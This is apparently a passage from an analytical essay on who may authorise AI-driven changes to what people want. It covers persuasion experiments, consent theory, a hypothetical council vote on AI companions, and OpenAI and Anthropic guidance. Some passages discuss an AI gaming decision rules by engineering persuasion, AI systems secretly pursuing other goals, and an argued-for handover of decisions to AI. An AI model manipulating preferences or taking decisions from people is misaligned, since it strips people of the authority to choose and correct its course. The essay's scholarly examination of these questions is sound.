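Attitudes have received more attention. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations intended to persuade lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the most persuasive model moved people by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up a month later with people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained. Changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so some participants presumably changed their minds for bad reasons.

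In these experiments, two versions of GPT-4o that differed mainly in the training OpenAI added after building the basic model were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, so a forecast based on one version could become wrong after a routine update. The researchers also trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose replies. This made the open-source models about 2.3 points more persuasive. That improvement required the predictions to have some accuracy, so it is evidence that AI can forecast changes in attitude over a few minutes. It also shows how easily developers can use such a forecaster to cause the changes it predicts.

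Effects were smaller in experiments on elections. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), voters talked briefly to an AI that supported a candidate or a ballot measure. Roughly a third of the effect persisted more than a month later. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, the American conversations moved support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, estimates that political advertising usually shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two figures are not directly comparable, because someone can move 4 points towards a candidate and still vote for the other one. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

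How an AI is presented can change its influence, but doesn't always. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved views on policy by 9.7 points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference. By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people were less easily persuaded when they thought the model was politically biased. A board therefore could not assume that a trial of an unnamed chatbot would predict the effects of one with the health service's logo.

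Forecasts of attitudes may also be poor guides to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, with 14,779 British adults in total, in which an AI tried to persuade people to sign real petitions. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures. Giving people information was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The AI seems to have changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and behaviour mainly among those who did.

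The lack of a correlation is only suggestive, because it rests on 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and 8 in the other. The participants were also paid for their attention, and signing a petition takes little effort. Even so, a board that asked only whether users wanted more AI company might miss a companion that got them to act on that desire more often without changing the desire itself.

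### What is known about deeper values

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond attitudes to values, which it defines as deeper principles that guide people across many situations. This is narrower than "preference" as the board has been using the word. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI could distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements on their behalf or take over decisions that should express their own values. Among the severe problems, the potential to distort beliefs was the most common, and it appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

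That rate is low, but if 10,000 users each had one conversation with a companion service every weekday, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 50 such conversations a week. The number could be higher, because Sharma and colleagues found the problems more often in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones.

The analysis mostly measures potential harm, because each transcript covers one conversation and rarely reveals what happened to the user's values afterwards. But a few users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users also gave more positive ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these problems. If the companion's users do the same, the board can't rely on good ratings to show that users' values are intact.

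Researchers have measured how values change over years and, in persuasion experiments, how AI changes attitudes over days or weeks. These studies don't show how AI changes values over years.

### Which forecasts the board could rely on

The board has the most reason to trust forecasts of the companion's average effect over a few weeks. Kirk and colleagues have already measured something similar, and the board could run its own trial comparing people who use the same version of the companion with a group that doesn't. It could ask the AI for a forecast before the trial and keep the forecast from participants until the trial ends. A few such trials would begin to give the AI a track record on the kind of question the board needs answered.

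A forecast for the whole first year is much less certain, even if the first month goes exactly as predicted. Suppose each month of use adds 5 points to users' wish for AI company. If 40% of any effect survives each following month, as was roughly true of the political conversations with GPT-4o, the total will level off at about 5/(1 − 0.4) = 8.3 points. If nothing fades, it will reach 60 points after twelve months. Both forecasts predict 5 points after the first month, but they differ after the second, at 7 points and 10, so the board would learn much more from a slightly longer trial. It still wouldn't know whether the effect changes later, for instance when users' friends start using companions too.

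The board should expect forecasts for individual users to be less accurate, however far ahead they look, because people's answers vary even when their preferences don't. Models may predict which way national opinion will drift over several years, but they tend to underestimate how far. GPT-4o also missed a turning point, the kind of change a board would most want to know about in advance.

A forecast that most people will count an AI among their closest friends in thirty years has no track record behind it. The AI could still give a probability to two decimal places, and that number would look the same in the board's papers as its forecast for next month. The board could ask the AI to state, beside each figure, how many similar forecasts it has made and how they turned out.

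## Who can authorise an action that changes what people want

Suppose a city council is deciding whether to give every household an AI companion. Today 35% of residents support the programme. The council's AI forecasts that in ten years 75% will support it if the council adopts it now, and 20% will if the council turns it down. Suppose also that the forecast is accurate and that, in each case, everyone who doesn't support the programme opposes it.

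If the council adopts the programme, three quarters of residents will later think it was right to do so. If it refuses, four fifths will later think it was right to refuse. Because a majority will approve of either decision, later approval can't be used to choose between them. The table shows how four possible rules would work.

| Rule | Adopting | Refusing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority today must support the choice | 35%, fails | 65%, passes | Refuse |
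| A majority in ten years must support the choice | 75%, passes | 80%, passes | None |
| Both majorities must support the choice | Fails | Passes | Refuse |
| Approval lapses after a set period unless residents renew it | Possible for a while | Happens if the approval lapses | Depends on who votes, and when |

A council that follows today's majority would refuse a programme most people now oppose, even if the AI predicted that 99% would support it afterwards. The AI therefore gains nothing by designing the programme to win people over. But today's majority can be badly wrong. In a nineteenth-century town where only men voted, most of them could have used this rule to refuse women the vote, although hardly anyone there now would want to take it away.

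Following the predicted majority doesn't settle the council's decision, because each choice would have majority support. The council could choose the option with the larger majority, which is refusal, by 80% to 75%. But that five-point margin is smaller than the average error of 6.4 points in Ghenis's longest test of opinion forecasts. Choosing the larger majority would also favour whichever option left the fewest people disagreeing with it, and an AI could exploit that by making a programme more persuasive.

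Requiring both majorities gives a clear answer here, but in other cases it can rule out every option. Suppose 60% of people support the companion programme today, but only 40% would support it after living with it for ten years, while 70% would support it after ten years without it. Adoption then lacks majority support later, and refusal lacks it both now and later. The council still has to adopt or refuse the programme, so the result will be whichever option it treats as the default.

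Temporary approval lets the council learn while the programme runs. Residents who doubt the programme might still accept a pilot that ends unless they vote to renew it. Suppose support rises by 4 points a year among people who have companions and falls by 1.5 points a year among people who don't. A citywide pilot would have 43% support after two years and would lapse, but after four years it would have 51% and continue. Whoever sets the length of the pilot may therefore determine whether the programme continues.

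A smaller pilot is safer. If only a tenth of residents have companions, support across the city after four years will be 0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 29% = 31.2%, so the residents whom the pilot has changed can't outvote everyone else. This resembles the chain of delegates, but with real residents instead of predicted ones. A small pilot works only if the council can take the companions back, which may be difficult once people are attached to them.

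### Consent before and after the change

The same problem arises for a single person, without any vote. People usually authorise something that will happen to them by agreeing to it first. Without this *prior consent*, an operation could be an assault. Consent works best when people know what they are agreeing to, but someone who will want different things after an experience may not know.

John Stuart Mill generally thought that adults are the best judges of their own interests, but he made an exception for irrevocable decisions about the distant future. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) quotes Mill's reason, which is that people's judgement deserves deference when it rests on experience, but much less when they form it in advance and can't reverse it later.

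People sometimes give prior consent to protect themselves from a change of mind. Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him, because he knows the Sirens' song will change what he wants. Dworkin thinks the crew may ignore him even if he claims to have changed his mind, since that is the change he wanted to guard against. The argument from prior consent seems more convincing here than in the case of Parfit's young Russian, because Odysseus will recover once the ship has passed the Sirens, while the Russian's new preferences may last for the rest of his life.

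Electorates can bind themselves too. Dworkin imagines voters who want a tax increase to halt inflation, knowing that they will resent their smaller pay packets. Dworkin also suggests that rational people would take out "social insurance policies" by allowing a government to restrict them in limited ways before they make decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and hard to reverse. Because they can't list those decisions beforehand, they would be giving the government nearly unlimited authority unless they set careful limits. In some cases Dworkin would accept an enforced waiting period but not a ban. The city's residents could similarly vote now that any companion programme must stop after four years and can't restart until everyone has lived without it for a year.

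Young children can't consent beforehand to their upbringing, so Dworkin appeals to *future-oriented consent*, meaning what the child will come to welcome. Parents are betting that the child will one day see that the restrictions were wise. Dworkin is wary of philosophers who extend this to adults by claiming that interference only carries out what people "really" want.

In one of Dworkin's examples, a driver knows the risks of injury but thinks the nuisance of a seat belt outweighs them. After a serious crash, he would admit that the nuisance had been trivial. If we say that he fails to appreciate the consequences of not wearing a seat belt, we can easily confuse a forecast of his injuries with a forecast of how he will evaluate them, because "consequences" covers both. Dworkin observes that people are more reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values, so an overseer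 should distinguish between the two forecasts.

In *Justifying Paternalism*, Rosemary Carter (1977) based a full theory of paternalism on consent. Van De Veer (1979) quotes her conditions in a critical reply, *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*. The person must explicitly consent before or after the interference, or be disposed to consent afterwards if asked or given a relevant piece of information. Carter does not count later consent produced by the interference itself, as in brainwashing.

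In the city, at most 20% of residents would support the programme in ten years whether or not the council adopted it. So at least 55 of the 75 percentage points of later support exist only because of the programme, and excluding them leaves far less than a majority.

Read strictly, however, the exclusion goes too far. Mill describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time for anyone to warn him. If a passer-by pulls him back and then explains, he will probably consent afterwards, and he is alive to do so partly because of the rescue. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that whether later consent counts depends on how the intervention led to it. Brainwashing bypasses people's reasoning, but the man at the bridge can think about what happened and object. Chwang also accepts that ordinary parents instil the values by which their children later approve of their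 upbringing, and thinks this differs from what a cult does, but does not say exactly how. The council would therefore have to find out how the companions produced those 55 points, and then decide whether that was manipulation under definitions that are themselves disputed.

Most of Chwang's paper argues that the objections to later consent apply equally to prior consent. For example, critics point out that the person could die before giving later consent. Chwang replies that a surgeon can also be wrong about prior consent, if someone has forged the evidence of it. In both cases, we can judge people by what they reasonably expected. That seems fair to the surgeon, but it creates a problem for AI oversight. If a reasonable expectation of consent is enough to authorise an action, then the authority comes from whoever supplies that expectation, which in the city is the AI.

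Chwang also distinguishes consent from gladness. In an example from Van De Veer, thugs knock out a traveller, who therefore misses a plane that later explodes. The traveller may be glad it happened and still want compensation. Conversely, people can agree to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant without wanting to go there. Chwang therefore takes consent to involve not minding, meaning giving up any claim to compensation or redress. The 75% figure doesn't measure this, because some residents might love their companions and still hold that the council had no right to change what they want. The AI would have to forecast separately whether residents would give up such claims.

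The most serious objection is that a man may not ignore a woman's refusal of sex even if he expects her not to mind afterwards. Chwang replies that sexual relations need special rules, under which a refusal at the time can outweigh consent given earlier or later. People might reasonably want the same protection for their deepest values. If so, the opposition of 65% of residents today would outweigh any forecast that they will later approve.

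### A patient with two sets of preferences

In one real case, a medical treatment changed the person who had to authorise it. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. For three years, electrodes in his brain had delivered a current that helped him move, but the current had also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, ran up serious debts and was no longer competent to make his own decisions. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the current, his judgement returned but he was left bedridden. According to Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), the margin between the two states had narrowed as the disease progressed, until no setting gave him both mobility and a sound mind.

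The patient could live in a nursing home with a clear head, or receive stimulation and live in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move. The doctors considered him competent with the stimulation off, so he made the choice then. He chose stimulation, and they arranged his legal commitment to the ward, as he wished.

The patient's prior consent supports what the doctors did. It is also a strong form of self-binding, because he knew he would lose the competence to reconsider. His later approval would have added little, because if he had said he was delighted while manic, Carter's condition would have excluded that approval on the grounds that the current had helped to produce it.

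This case is easier than the city's because the patient was competent to decide in only one of his two states. Companion users may be competent both before and after their preferences change. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) discusses an invented patient in a similar position. Ruth has bowel cancer and a stimulator for Parkinson's disease. With the device on, her mood is low and she prefers a simple operation that would leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove it. In both states she understands her options and can weigh them, so she meets the legal test for making her own decision.

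Meier and D'Sa propose asking such patients twice, once in each state, and see five ways to proceed if the answers differ. The table applies these options to a user deciding whether to keep an AI companion.

| Strategy | For a companion user | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice made in the person's usual state | Ask while the user has the companion, if that is now normal | The usual state may change later |
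| Follow the latest choice | Ask again just before renewing the service | It may catch the person in an unusual state |
| Follow the earliest choice | Rely on what the user wanted before the first conversation | The person has had the least time to think |
| Record the reasons given in each state and discuss them in the other | Show users what they wrote before they started | The person is always in one state or the other |
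| Redesign the options until both states favour the same one | Look for a companion that users would choose before and after using it | There may be no such option |

English law favours the latest choice, since an earlier decision can't bind a patient who still has capacity. Meier and D'Sa don't recommend one strategy for every patient. They think discussing the recorded reasons would probably give the most detailed picture, but the patient would have no neutral standpoint for comparing them. People often can't tell which parts of their reasoning come from the stimulator's current. Doctors also can't simply prefer the patient's state without stimulation, because over the years a stimulator may become part of who someone is.

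Asking twice is practical because most effects of the stimulator fade within hours of turning it off. Meier and D'Sa consider it impractical for electroconvulsive therapy because the effects last longer. Nobody can switch off the effects of a year of conversations with the companion. A health service could pause the companion for a month and then ask users whether they want it back, but they would still remember it, and some might say yes mainly because they missed it.

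### Policies that people approve of once they have them

Governments face a milder version of Ruth's problem whenever they choose a default. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) examines a popular test for nudges based on whether they make people better off by their own standards. The test works well when people already know what they want and a nudge helps them get it, as a clearer sign would. It also works when people want help with self-control. It gives no single answer when people would be content with several outcomes, or when the nudge creates the preferences by which they judge it.

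*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose health insurer automatically enrols her in its cheap Bronze plan. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default were a more generous plan, she would prefer that one. In either case, whoever chose the default could truthfully claim that Mary approves.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same gap in decisions about life-changing experiences, where people might be happy with their choice either way. They suggest that measures of welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared. This could help the city, because people who love their companions and people who never had them might agree that fewer suicides would be better, and the AI could forecast the number. They would find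 it harder to agree on whether an evening with an AI is worth as much as an evening with a neighbour.

### Hanson's ban and veto

In Hanson's futarchy, elected representatives define welfare and speculators estimate which policies will raise it. A policy that changed people's values could therefore also change how their representatives define welfare. Hanson has two rules that bear on this.

Under Hanson's proposal, a valid policy may not "substantially and systematically" influence how welfare is defined or measured. Hanson also wants the agencies that measure welfare to be independent enough that changes in other institutions don't distort their reports. If a proposal mixes policy with values, Hanson suggests splitting it. For example, two nations might sign a treaty under which each gives weight to the other's welfare. Speculators could assess the practical terms, while elected representatives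 decided whether to change the definition of welfare.

The other rule is a veto based on how representatives will define welfare after a delay, such as a year. A proposal fails if speculators in a separate market clearly estimate that it will lower welfare under that later definition, even if speculators expect it to raise welfare as defined today. Hanson added this rule to catch mistakes in the definition. Suppose the city's measure of welfare counts loneliness but leaves out time spent with friends, and speculators expect the companions to raise measured welfare by 2 points. Someone who notices the omission can bet that representatives will correct it within the year. If speculators then clearly expect the corrected measure to show a loss of 3 points, the programme fails.

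The veto can fail when the programme changes the values of the people who will write next year's definition. If residents and their representatives stop caring about time with friends, nobody corrects the omission, the forecast stays at +2 and the programme goes ahead. The ban is supposed to prevent this, and if courts could enforce it perfectly, future definitions would provide an independent check.

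But a strict ban would also block some of the learning the veto relies on. People might need a year with the companions to realise that they miss their friends and that the measure should count this. The programme would then have influenced the definition by teaching people something. Judges would have to decide whether a policy was likely to educate voters or capture them, and they could not get that answer from a betting market.

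The city also can't split the programme as Hanson would split a treaty, because the new preferences come with the companions. And a one-year delay is too short for a change that takes a decade. If support rises by 4 points a year, it will reach only 39% by the end of the delay, and next year's definition of welfare may be almost the same as today's.

Hanson accepts that the veto might give extra power to representatives with inside knowledge of how the definition will change. That drawback seems acceptable because the veto can only stop policies. An AI that could forecast a new definition could not use that forecast to get a policy adopted.

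### Present people, future people and AI

A simple answer is that people living now should decide, because they exist and we can ask them. Ghenis, whose tests of opinion forecasts came up earlier, hopes to use such forecasts to align AI but reaches a version of this answer. Ghenis holds that predicting people will come to endorse something doesn't justify doing it now, and that nobody should use a forecast to override what people explicitly want today without a democratic mandate. Ghenis also wants forecasters to publish their methods and assumptions and give people a way to appeal.

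The council could still show residents the forecast. Some opponents might change their minds if they learned that most people end up liking the programme, but the forecast might alarm others. If support then rose above half, the council would have its mandate. Residents could also give a mandate in advance by authorising the council to act on certain kinds of forecast. This would be another of Dworkin's blank cheques, and residents would be wise to exclude forecasts of their own approval from it.

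A survey alone is not enough to consult people alive today. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how AI should behave. They largely agreed with its existing guidelines, and it made some changes where they disagreed. Their answers were useful to OpenAI, but the respondents had no power to authorise anything on behalf of everyone else who uses its models. If the company repeats the survey every year, a growing share of respondents will also have formed their opinions while using the product.

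People who can't vote now also have something at stake. A child of eight has no vote on the programme but will live with it as an adult. People who aren't born yet can neither consent nor refuse. The council could appoint a representative for them, as courts do for children, but what they will want depends on the decision. In one future, 75% want the companions, and in the other, 80% don't. To speak for either group, the representative would have to assume the decision had already gone that group's way.

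The representative could do better by defending interests that both groups share. Dworkin argues that people need some goods, such as health, to pursue almost any idea of a good life. The ability to reverse the council's decision seems to be another such good, since either population might be unhappy with what it inherited. A representative with this brief would have little to say about whether AI friendship is good, but could insist on a small pilot and on keeping enough clubs and volunteers going for the city to manage without the companions.

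A more radical answer is that people shouldn't make such decisions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that most high-stakes decisions should eventually pass to AI systems that think carefully about ethics and change their values in response to good arguments. The blogger expects these systems to become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people, and fears that people will otherwise lock in this century's moral mistakes. On this view, today's residents and those in ten years' time could both be wrong about the companions.

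The proposal requires strong evidence that the AI systems aren't secretly pursuing other goals. The systems should also have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and Bentham's Bulldog says that current systems' preferences aren't yet stable enough. They should have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then gone through a period in which people made the important decisions with the systems' advice.

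If there are moral truths and the AI systems can find them, their answer wouldn't depend on the preferences of either people who grew up with AI companions or people who didn't. If there are none, Bentham's Bulldog would have the systems act like a parliament in which each moral theory holds seats in proportion to how many people would accept it after ideal reflection. But the two groups might accept different theories even after such reflection. The AI systems would then have to choose whose reflection to count, when their own earlier decisions had shaped the people they were choosing between.

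Bentham's Bulldog compares authorising a handover to AI to electing representatives, but voters can remove representatives at the next election. He replies that good decisions may matter more than who makes them, and that people could keep control of the resources nearest to them while AI managed the rest of the universe. Under that compromise, a city would presumably still decide whether its residents should have AI companions.

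### Parents, teachers and legislators

One objection is that this standard is too high. Parents, teachers and legislators change what people want all the time, and hardly anyone asks who authorised them to. Schools teach children to enjoy poetry without their consent. When a government bans smoking in pubs, some smokers come to prefer the cleaner air.

The objection is right that authorities can't always avoid shaping preferences. The council will shape them even if it refuses, because support would then fall to 20%. A rule against ever changing what people want would therefore leave the council no permitted option. Chwang notes that young children are a special case because they may have no earlier view for their upbringing to overrule. Somebody has to teach them something, and a parent who tried to teach them no values would be making a strange choice for them.

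But people limit the authority of parents, teachers and legislatures. Parents lose most of their power when their children grow up. Pupils have many teachers, who disagree with one another, and most parents can complain about a school or choose another. Voters can replace a legislature, although it may have influenced them by then. A single AI model in every home could change what everyone wants in the same direction, and a routine update could alter that direction overnight. So the comparison supports giving an AI tutor some of a teacher's freedom, provided that other people can see what it teaches and overrule it.

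Dworkin proposes two limits for legislators that would also suit an AI. The authorities must carry a heavy burden of proof about the harm they want to prevent and how likely it is, and they must use the least restrictive means available, even if it costs more. Dworkin designed these limits for laws that restrict people, whereas the companion programme offers them something, but the limits still seem appropriate when an offer is likely to change the people who accept it. The council would have to show that the companions do more for lonely residents than a cheaper service that doesn't change their preferences, or a more expensive one staffed by volunteers.

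### What current rules require

OpenAI's rules now deal directly with predicted preferences. Its Model Spec describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced a new version, organised around five values, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026. One value is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) defines as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

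Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* discusses OpenAI's guidance on this question. A model may point out that a user will probably regret sending an angry email, and help the user think again. But it should not treat its forecast of the user's eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". An AI that followed this guidance could give the city council its forecast of 75% support, but could not treat the forecast as permission.

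The same principle applies to ordinary requests. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a user who asks for help comparing job offers. If the user has previously said they want predictable hours, the model may assume they still do, as long as it states the assumption and lets the user correct it.

OpenAI gives less support to self-binding. If a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a cake, the model should check first, then order the cake if the user explicitly overrides the earlier instruction. Mowshowitz thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly, or at least make their earlier instructions harder to override. OpenAI's rule resembles English law on patients, under which the latest competent decision prevails. With an AI companion, a user who had asked it to limit their conversations could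 cancel the limit at the moment they most wanted to talk.

Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI has moved its guidance on controlling side effects to a level that users can override. This makes sense when the side effect is an unwanted file on the user's own computer, but it is less reassuring when the side effect is a change in the user's preferences, because the person being changed is the one who can waive the protection. The Spec also describes an aim, and according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company says its current models don't yet fully reflect it.

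Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's greater reliance on rules. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and respect users' right to reach their own conclusions by their own reasoning. These principles would count against an AI companion that tried to make itself indispensable, but they don't settle whether a city may offer one to everybody.

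The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than the draft that Franklin and colleagues quoted, banning purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones. The ban applies when a technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An AI companion that openly offered pleasant conversation might create a lasting wish for more of it without meeting those conditions. A regulator who wanted to intervene would have to show that the new preference was itself a significant harm, and by then most of the people who held it might disagree.
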